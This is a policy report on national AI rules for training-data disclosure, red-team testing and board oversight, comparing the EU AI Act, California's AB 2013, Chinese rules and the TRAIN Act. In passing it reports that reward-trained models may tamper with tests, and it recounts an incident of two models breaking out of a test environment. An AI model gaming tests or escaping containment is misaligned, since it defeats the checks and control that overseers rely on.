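# Mandatory training disclosure, red-team testing and board-level ethics oversight in national AI policy

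## Three kinds of rule and how to judge them

Mandatory training disclosure, red-team testing and board-level ethics oversight are three requirements that governments have proposed or adopted for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A disclosure rule requires a company to reveal how it trains its models. A testing rule requires the company to have people try to make a model misbehave, usually before release. A board oversight rule makes the company's directors responsible for the ethics and safety of its AI. These requirements often appear together in laws, failed bills and companies' promises to governments. They mostly cover developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Only a handful of companies build these, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

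### What a developer knows and others do not

The case for all three requirements starts from how training works. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The developer starts with random weights and has the model work through a huge quantity of text (web pages, books, computer code), predicting each fragment of a word from the ones before it. A program measures the error, normally as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text, including harmful text.

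A second stage turns this raw ability into a product. People mark the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The developer also sets tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that runs, and rewards success. If the reward is poorly designed, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them.

A developer makes thousands of choices that nobody can infer from the finished product. Its staff know which data they used and which they filtered out, what they rewarded, how the model did in internal trials and who objected to the launch date, while a customer sees only the model's answers. But even the developer has to find out by experiment what the model will do, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line, and it may not have tested for the right things.

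In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Two months later, according to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in, and that executives had wanted to speed up testing, which went without adequate security checks. Supporters of disclosure will say that the EU should not have had to rely on a blog post. Supporters of testing will say that outsiders with no launch date to meet might have caught the problem, and supporters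 of board oversight will ask why the staff's warnings did not reach someone with the power to stop the work. It is much harder to say whether any of these remedies would have prevented the break-in.

### What each requirement acts on

Disclosure rules require developers to share information they already have, and much depends on who receives it. A regulator can receive trade secrets that a company would never publish. A business that builds on the model needs to know its limits, and an author may only want to know whether the company used her books. Some rules cover training data, the material from which a model learns, while others cover training methods, computing power or the dangers that the developer found.

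In red-team testing, testers pose as criminals, write deceptive prompts, or give the model tools and an opportunity to misuse them, and they record what happens. This can reveal things about the model that nobody knew, including its developer, but the model changes only if someone fixes the problems the testers found. Audits are different, although laws and press reports often treat the two as the same. An auditor may examine a model, or may check only whether a company followed its own procedures, much as a financial auditor checks a company's accounts without judging the quality of its products.

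Board oversight covers decisions about whether to release a model, delay it, or spend more on safeguards. Directors can delegate this work to a board committee, a few directors who receive reports and question managers. An AI ethics board is usually weaker, a panel of outsiders whose advice the company can ignore. Some companies have given such panels real powers, so whether a body sees the test results and can delay a launch matters more than its name.

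The requirements depend on one another. Goodman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, describes accountability as a chain in which documents and access support independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability and regulation. A tester who knows nothing about how a model was made has to guess where to probe. If the tester finds a problem but nobody with authority has to read the result, the launch can go ahead as planned. In Goodman's account, consequences come from courts, regulators and customers. A board committee is meant to impose them from inside the company, and sooner.

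### From statute to pledge

Politicians and companies use the word "commitment" for arrangements with very different force. The strongest is a statute with a penalty for breaking it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). 高 notes that the duties on model providers had by then applied for a year, during which the Commission could not enforce them.

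Statutes also differ in the size of their penalties. Illinois passed a law on frontier models in July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million after that. The law's audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For them, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue, compared with 3% or more in the EU, and the gap widens as revenue grows because the Illinois maximum is fixed. A large developer could treat the Illinois fine as a business expense, though the publicity might still deter it.

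An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can bind companies only where Congress has already given the president that power, and a later president can cancel it. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, now defunct, applied mainly to the government, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. President Trump's order of June 2026 invites developers to show agencies their models early but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

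A customer that spends enough can impose rules without a new law. Goodman recommended that the US government require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound AI governance for whatever AI they use in that work. Companies that depend on federal contracts would have to comply, though those with no interest in federal money could ignore the requirement.

The third kind of rule is the voluntary pledge. Seven AI companies made safety promises to the Biden administration in July 2023 and eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that Trump called "morally binding", but Duball reported that nobody had announced any means of enforcing it. A company that breaks a pledge risks embarrassment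 and perhaps the government's anger, and that risk is sometimes enough to make companies comply.

Laws can give voluntary pledges more force. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks and go into many products) is voluntary, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that companies sign it to demonstrate compliance with a mandatory Act. American state laws instead require a developer to publish its safety framework, the written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments and suiting a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

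"Mandatory" properly describes statutes with penalties and the regulations that agencies make under them, but not pledges. An executive order is mandatory only so far as it uses a power that a statute grants, and a purchasing condition is mandatory only for companies that want the business.

By that standard, national rules in December 2026 are uneven. Disclosure and testing are binding in the EU. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists a published summary of training content among the duties. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, but the Act lets them do so in-house and does not require a board committee. The United States has no federal statute imposing any of the three. California's law on frontier models, in force since 1 January 2026, requires published risk assessments and safety disclosures (Center Forward, 2026). New York and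 Illinois have enacted similar laws that start to apply in 2027, and only Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The US call for board committees on AI safety comes from the White House accord, whose pledges remain voluntary, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). China requires providers of public generative AI services to explain their training data to regulators on request, and to carry out a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their risks. Neither country's AI law requires a board committee to oversee AI.

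### A chain of four links

A binding rule can still achieve nothing. For one of these requirements to make people safer, four things have to hold, and each depends on the one before it:

1. The rule is specified well, so that doing what it demands would matter.
2. Companies comply with it.
3. Their conduct changes: they train, test or release models differently from how they would have done without the rule.
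4. Harm falls as a result.

A rule can require disclosure about outside testing without requiring the testing itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, recounts how California's legislators put a duty to hire outside evaluators into their bill and later removed it. The final text only requires developers to disclose whether they used one, so a developer that answers "no" has fully complied.

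Compliance without a change in conduct is harder to spot. CSIS found that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. If a law requires what companies already do, they can all obey it without changing anything. Such a law may still be useful if it stops a company from cutting its safety work when a competitor pulls ahead, but to show this, a researcher would have to know what the company would have done without the law. Even a change in conduct may not reduce harm if the danger comes from another company's model or from a use that no tester thought of.

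Most research stops at the second link, partly because compliance is easier to observe than conduct. Anyone can check whether a company has published its safety framework and compare it with the legal text, and several groups grade companies in this way. CSIS cites a tracker of the pledges that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, on which Anthropic got a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. But outsiders do not see the meetings and training runs where conduct happens. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because there are few frontier developers and they sell the same models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, therefore calls the combined effect of three state laws a de facto national standard, which leaves hardly any American developer outside the rules to serve as a control.

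Rules are also hard to judge by the harm they prevent. The American laws target very rare events, and CSIS puts the usual threshold at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. As a hypothetical example, if such a catastrophe had a 2% chance of happening in any given year and a law cut this to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from about 82% to about 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the law had worked, even though it had halved the annual risk. Everyday harms such as fraud are frequent enough to count, but someone still has to establish which of them a particular model caused and which the rule prevented.

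Restaurant hygiene grades show the whole chain in a setting where every link is easier to measure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the result of their latest health inspection at the entrance as a letter, A, B or C. The specification is hard to fault because the information is simple and customers see it when they are choosing where to eat. Compliance was also easy to check. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores had risen and that customers had begun to respond to the grades. Scores can rise because inspectors become more lenient, but Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20%. For years this was a standard example of disclosure that works through to the fourth link.

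*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, used more hospital data and better methods to retest the claim that restaurant grading in Los Angeles reduced illness, and found that the evidence did not support it. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. It fell in the same way in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. Researchers could draw on thousands of restaurants, routine inspections, hospital records and comparisons with neighbouring counties, yet the mistake about illness still took sixteen years to find. A study of frontier AI rules would have only a handful of companies to examine and no similar group outside the rules to compare them with.

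## What laws require developers to disclose about training data

A law on training data can require anything from a sentence about "public websites" to a copy of every file. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible requirements into five levels by what the developer must hand over.

### Five levels of disclosure

At the lowest level of disclosure, the developer describes the dataset's size, its broad sources, how staff cleaned it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. A company that wants to build a customer-service tool in Polish could learn from this whether the model was trained on much Polish text. At the next level, the developer describes the supply chain: who collected the data and when, which licences and consents the developer has, and what it paid the people who labelled the material. Privacy regulators,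 labour groups, and publishers deciding what to charge for a licence could use this information.

The other three levels give access to the data itself. With membership access, someone submits a document and gets a yes or no on whether the training data contains it. Authors want this, as do researchers who suspect that a model had already seen the exam questions on which it scored so well. Membership access works best for long, distinctive texts such as novels, because a short, common text such as a proverb turns up in thousands of places. Partial access provides samples, or perhaps the prompts that the developer used to generate artificial data. A researcher can study the samples but cannot conclude that something is absent from the rest. Full access provides everything, so an auditor or a court's expert could search the data and test the developer's description against it. It also exposes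 the developer's trade secrets and any personal information in the files.

Outsiders who have only the finished model can rarely check a developer's description of its training data. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, even when someone tries hard to extract it. A developer may also list data it never used or omit data it did use. Omissions are harder to catch because an investigator has to suspect what is missing before looking for it.

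### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. Free and open-source models are not exempt. Providers must use the official template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July 2025. The Act's preamble sets two competing aims for the summary, which should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights but also protect trade secrets. It should therefore be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed".

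The form covers all data used at every stage of training, from the first pass over raw text to the final fine-tuning, whether or not anyone owns the data. It leaves out documents that a chatbot looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form as a six-page document in three sections.

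In Section 1, the provider identifies itself and the model, then gives the languages in the data, the latest date of collection and the general types of content, such as fiction or source code. It reports the size of the data by ticking one of three bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so one dataset in the middle band can be 10,000 times the size of another.

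Section 2 lists the sources, and the detail required varies a great deal from one kind to another:

| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Names and links for the "large" ones, a general description of the others |
| Data under a commercial licence | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if the public already knows of them, otherwise a general description |
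| Material the provider scraped from the web | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data, meaning the output of other AI models | Whether it used any, and which models produced it |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned itself | A description in prose |

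The European Commission justifies requiring almost no disclosure about licensed data on the grounds that the rights-holders are parties to the contracts. That is true of a publisher that signs a deal, but the form treats deals the same way when a publisher or collecting society signs on behalf of an author, who may not be a party to the contract.

The list of domain names is the most specific part of the form. It shows that the provider scraped "example.com", but not which pages. Small companies list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a website is not on the list, the Commission recommends that the provider tell rights-holders on request whether it scraped the site and used protected works from it, but the provider can refuse.

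Section 3 covers how the provider handled the data. EU copyright law generally lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. The provider describes what it did to respect such notices and to remove illegal material, such as images of child abuse. It does not have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable, which is often the information competitors most want.

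For models that reach the EU market on or after 2 August 2025, the training data summary is due at launch. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to find. A provider that trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary's content.

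The EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The law delays the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It does not change the dates for training summaries. On 24 August, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright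 rules, and that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training summary form.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the form correctly, order corrections and impose fines. It will not check whether a provider used any particular work, though an author who suspects that a summary conceals the use of her book can complain to the office.

### California's twelve items

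The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), usually called AB 2013, fits on three pages. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their own websites, including a "high-level summary" that covers at least twelve items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
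4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose
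10. the period of collection, and whether it continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The statute does not define "high-level" or provide an official form. Six of the items begin with "whether", so a developer can largely answer them with a yes or a no. For any model trained on the open web, the answer on copyright is bound to be yes, because copyright covers nearly everything people have written there recently. Readers therefore can't use that answer to distinguish one large developer from another.

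AB 2013 is broader than the EU rule in other respects. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power, and it applies to both free and paid services. A start-up that substantially modifies someone else's system counts as a developer, and "training" includes testing and validation.

California's statute took effect on 1 January 2026 but covers systems released since 1 January 2022. A developer that kept poor records in 2022 may struggle to comply, and California has no equivalent to the EU's extra two years to comply or its allowance for gaps that a provider can justify.

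California's training data transparency law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in national airspace, and systems built for national security or defence that only a federal body can use. None of these exemptions covers trade secrets. The law firm Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024) notes that the bill does not expressly let developers withhold trade secrets, but does not override their existing protection under Californian law. Whether developers can withhold them is therefore open to dispute, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the statute in court.

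AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. A public prosecutor would probably have to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over business practices that break other laws. The EU can fine a provider for a defective training-data summary.

### What regulators can see

The EU also requires providers to disclose more to officials than to the public. Under a separate part of Article 53, providers must keep technical documentation that includes where the training data came from and how they selected and filtered it. They must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, but authors and researchers have no right to read it.

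China's main rule requires disclosure only to regulators. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. When officials inspect a provider, it must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and the rules used to label it. It must also provide any necessary technical and data support, a phrase broad enough to include access to the data itself. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

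The measures do not require providers to publish a summary of their training data. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee recommended that providers publish a summary of the training material that involves intellectual property, and let outsiders ask through a complaints channel how providers had used it. The recommendation, which appeared in a document on basic security requirements for these services, is not binding. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025 and is also formally voluntary.

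Regulators who inspect training data can learn more than a published summary would tell them, but outsiders have to trust that the inspections happen. Readers can at least see when a public summary lacks detail, while hardly anyone outside the agency can tell whether a Chinese or European official ever asked for the data, or what the developer replied.

### Disclosure to a rights-holder on request

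In *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Kochetkov (2026) reviewed 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents from 2019 to 2026, mostly from the EU and the United States. None created a general duty for developers to acknowledge to authors that their work had been used in training. The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give authors a way to ask whether it had. In a one-page summary of the bill, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), Senator Peter Welch argues that copyright owners currently have no reliable way to confirm whether AI companies used their works, and that small creators suffer most.

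The U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), a bill, would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer to learn which of her works it used for training. She would file a draft subpoena with the clerk of any federal district court, along with a sworn declaration that she believes in good faith that the developer trained on her work and that she will use the answer only to protect her rights. If the papers are in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge first weighing her evidence. The developer would then have to promptly hand over copies of her works that it used, or records that identify them with certainty. She could also subpoena a company that assembles training data for others.

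A copyright holder who subpoenas a developer can ask only about her own works and must keep the answer confidential. A court can punish her if she acts in bad faith. If the developer ignores the subpoena, a court will presume that it copied the work unless it proves otherwise. This presumption costs nothing to administer and gives developers a reason to keep good records. But it establishes only that the developer copied the work, and the developer could still argue that the copying was legal.

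Developers could fairly object that a sincere belief is a low threshold for a request, and that thousands of authors might file at once. But each request concerns one owner's works, and a whole book is among the easier things to search for. Images and short texts would be harder.

The TRAIN Act is still a bill. Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced a House version in January 2026, LexBlog reported, and the Senate version is in committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *TRAIN Act*. Both versions lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the TRAIN Act's sponsors, has also drafted a much larger bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which includes a "Training Data Use Record". The record would help authors only if it listed individual works and they had a right to see it.

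The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 10 March, calls in its preamble for an itemised list of every copyrighted work that a provider used. The EU's intellectual property office could notify the owners, and a provider that was not fully transparent would face a presumption of use like the one in the TRAIN Act. Parliament holds that the identity of the third-party content a provider used is not in itself a trade secret, while the Commission designed its form to keep commercially sensitive information about sources confidential. If Parliament is right, trade secrecy no longer justifies much of the form's vagueness. An itemised list would still be very hard to compile, because copyright arises without registration and nobody has a complete catalogue of who owns what on the web.

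In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission defended the summary as a way for rights-holders to assess "what data modalities and type of content was used" and promised to explore further ways for them to get the information they need. A consultation on copyright and AI closed on 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). A legislative proposal may follow in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

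### What a novelist would learn

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer used her book to train a model it released in autumn 2026. Pirates have added the book to a free archive of 200,000 novels, and her website carries the first chapter. She could ask the chatbot to recite a page, but a failure would tell her little, because a model may be unable to repeat a book it was trained on. If it recites a famous line, that line may have come from a review.

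In the EU she can read the public summary, which will probably list fiction among the training data. The provider has to name the archive only if it counts as a "large" public dataset, meaning that it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets of its kind that the provider used. A novel of 100,000 words comes to roughly 130,000 tokens, so the archive's 200,000 novels hold about 26 billion. The threshold rises with the amount of public text used. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of it would have a threshold of 300 billion and could leave the archive unnamed, while a smaller developer that used 500 billion would have a threshold of 15 billion and would have to name it.

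A writer whose website carries one chapter of her book is unlikely to find the site in a developer's disclosure. If the developer scraped 20 million domains, it lists only the 2 million with the most content. She can write to the developer, but any answer would be voluntary. If the developer bought and scanned a printed copy, the disclosure covers the book only within a prose description of "other sources". If her publisher licensed the book, the disclosure shows only a ticked box for licensed data.

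A claimant who cannot show that a developer trained on its work may have trouble in court. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Hungary over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice several questions, two of them about training. Szpunar (2026), in the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, but discussed them anyway.

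The novelist would learn from California's documentation that the training data includes copyrighted material and, in general terms, where it came from. If the developer named a source, she could search it for her title, but the developer may consider "publicly available data from the internet" a sufficient high-level description. In China she would have no legal right to an answer. An official could ask the developer about the source and type of its data, but she would not normally see the reply.

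Only the TRAIN Act, if Congress passed it, would entitle an author to find out whether a developer trained on her particular book. Finding her title in the pirates' archive would probably be enough to show the good-faith belief she needs for a subpoena. Kochetkov recounts that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) a federal court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed copying, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Her case could therefore depend on whether the developer bought the book or took it from the archive. The subpoena would make the developer identify the book, but the bill does not expressly require it to say where it got the copy, so she might still lack the evidence she needs to win a lawsuit.

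## Whether training-data disclosure achieves its aims

The case for making developers describe their training data assumes that the law requires the facts people need, that developers report them truthfully, and that someone acts on them. Shen and colleagues argue that current laws fall short on each count, leaving what they call a specification gap, an enforcement gap and an impact gap. For the first two, they can point to the text of the laws and to what companies have published. Their evidence for the third comes mostly from other industries, where disclosure has a better record than they suggest.

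### What people need and what they get

California's AB 2013 acquired more purposes as it moved through the legislature in 2024, while the amount that developers had to disclose shrank. According to Shen and colleagues' history of the bill, one committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data went into an AI product. Another hoped that disclosure would reduce bias and false answers, and ease disputes over privacy and copyright. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers. Opponents objected that the terms were vague and that disclosure could hinder competition. Legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give a rough range for the data's size.

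These purposes require different information. A person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their personal details would have to search the data itself, and no current law allows them to. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represents a population fairly needs a large random sample. That sample would not show whether the model is biased, because developers can give scarce examples extra weight during training, and a model trained on balanced data can still be biased. A broad summary is enough for a buyer with a simple preference, such as a design agency that wants an image generator trained only on licensed pictures.

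OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted documents under AB 2013. They differ more in style than in substance:

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A short summary that touches on all twelve items | One brief statement for all its generative AI, from Search and YouTube to Gemini | Numbered answers to each item, with explanations |
| Copyright | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain | Data may include protected material, which Google uses under licence or as the law allows | Public web content may be subject to other people's rights, and some content is in the public domain |
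| Personal and consumer information | May be present, and OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | Some datasets include one or both | Personal information is "incidentally" present, and Anthropic uses tools to obscure sensitive data |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their data sources in broadly the same way, according to a comparison by the law firm Goodwin, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Both list public material, non-public data from partners, data from users and paid workers, and synthetic data, but neither names a dataset. Anthropic says it gathers public pages with a general-purpose web crawler, while OpenAI does not explain how it collects them. OpenAI does say that its data collection began around 2018 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

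These documents rely heavily on the word "may". Shen and colleagues report that when US law made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company runs little risk by over-reporting. Similarly, nobody can accuse an AI developer of hiding copyrighted works or personal information if it states that its data may include them. Shen and colleagues rate Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three but conclude that none is specific enough to protect anyone's data or change how companies train. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) predicts that other developers will copy the approach, making it the standard in practice.

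### How much detail a state can demand

California could require more disclosure, but xAI argues that AB 2013 already requires too much. The company sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a limited summary of its training data the next day. Its constitutional arguments concern trade secrets, free speech and vagueness.

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that a trade secret can be property. xAI contends that its choice of data is valuable because competitors do not know it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, finds this argument partly persuasive because the law covers models released as far back as 2022, when developers had no notice of any duty to disclose. But he thinks the documents from OpenAI and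 Anthropic weaken the claim. If California's attorney general accepts them as sufficient, xAI will have to show why its summary would reveal more than theirs did.

On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he agreed that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had written about the industry in general and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

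If California accepts vaguer summaries, the law is easier to defend against the trade-secret claim, but people learn less from it.

The free-speech argument is xAI's strongest. American courts apply one of three tests to laws that compel speech. The most lenient applies when a law makes a business state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product. The middle test, for other commercial speech, requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The strictest requires a compelling interest and a close fit, and few laws survive it. xAI wants the strictest test, but Bernal applied the middle one because he thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech that helps customers compare products.

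Bernal was unconvinced by xAI's claim that consumers would gain nothing. In an extract from his order published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he writes that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about the datasets to make a useful evaluation. A single consumer who could do so would be enough to disprove that suggestion, so his position is compatible with Shen and colleagues' view that the summaries do little for most people. Bernal also thought there was too little evidence to decide whether the law demands more than it needs to. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but a company has to show that it is likely to win before a court will suspend a law.

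xAI also complains that the statute never defines "dataset" or "data point" and that its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal observed that the company had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He did not rule out the vagueness claim, but found too little in the record to say that xAI would probably win it.

On appeal, the attorney general called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, sided with the state, arguing in its account of the case, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that make accurate product information public. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's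 lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime.

The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now, but the court's reasoning could affect other disclosure laws. xAI wants to limit the lenient test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this limit would call into question the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and perhaps disclosure rules in finance and public health.

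### What providers have published in Europe

The EU has an official form for training-data summaries, so researchers can compare providers' answers. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for completed forms in January 2026, about five months after the duty took effect for new models. They used search engines and chatbots, then manually checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summary from any of them. A search of an index of open-source models turned up four summaries, from Hugging Face (for its SmolLM3 model), the Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus), the Polish project SpeakLeash (Bielik) and Bria AI (Bria 3.2). They included as a fifth document a file that accompanied Microsoft's Phi-4 because it resembled the form, although Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the AI Act.

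Blankvoort and colleagues broke the form down into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider had given its name and, separately, its contact details. Each check earned a full mark, half a mark or nothing, and important ones counted for more. One researcher scored each document and a second verified the scores. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency score, while checks on accessibility and ease of understanding made up a usefulness score. The figures below are percentages, and the rows for parts of the form show transparency:

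| Part of the form | SmolLM3 | Apertus | Bielik | Phi-4 | Bria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 69 | 87 | 89 | 87 | 70 |
| General information | 74 | 75 | 87 | 71 | 70 |
| Public datasets | 96 | 100 | 87 | 4 | 100 |
| Private datasets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| Scraped data | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 100 |
| User data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Synthetic and other data | 60 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
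| Data processing | 92 | 100 | 99 | 52 | 100 |
| Overall transparency | 83 (B+) | 93 (A) | 88 (B+) | 33 (D) | 87 (B+) |
| Overall usefulness | 86 (B+) | 97 (A+) | 71 (C+) | 25 (F) | 95 (A) |

Most of the faults were easy to fix. SmolLM3's summary was missing a field about synthetic data, and Bielik's referred to outside papers for details of its public datasets. Microsoft's file was much worse. In the field on the use of public data, Microsoft instead stated that it obeys the law on personal information. However, it released Phi-4 in December 2024, so a summary is not due until August 2027.

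A provider can score highly by completing the form well without disclosing much. Bria, for example, scored 100% on every kind of data source, but it trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires almost nothing. The sample also leans towards small and open projects, which have the least to lose from publishing.

The six large companies had not published the form at a time when the European Commission could not yet fine anyone. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that January that they were still working out what the rules required. Some developers still had not published it in August, when fines became possible.

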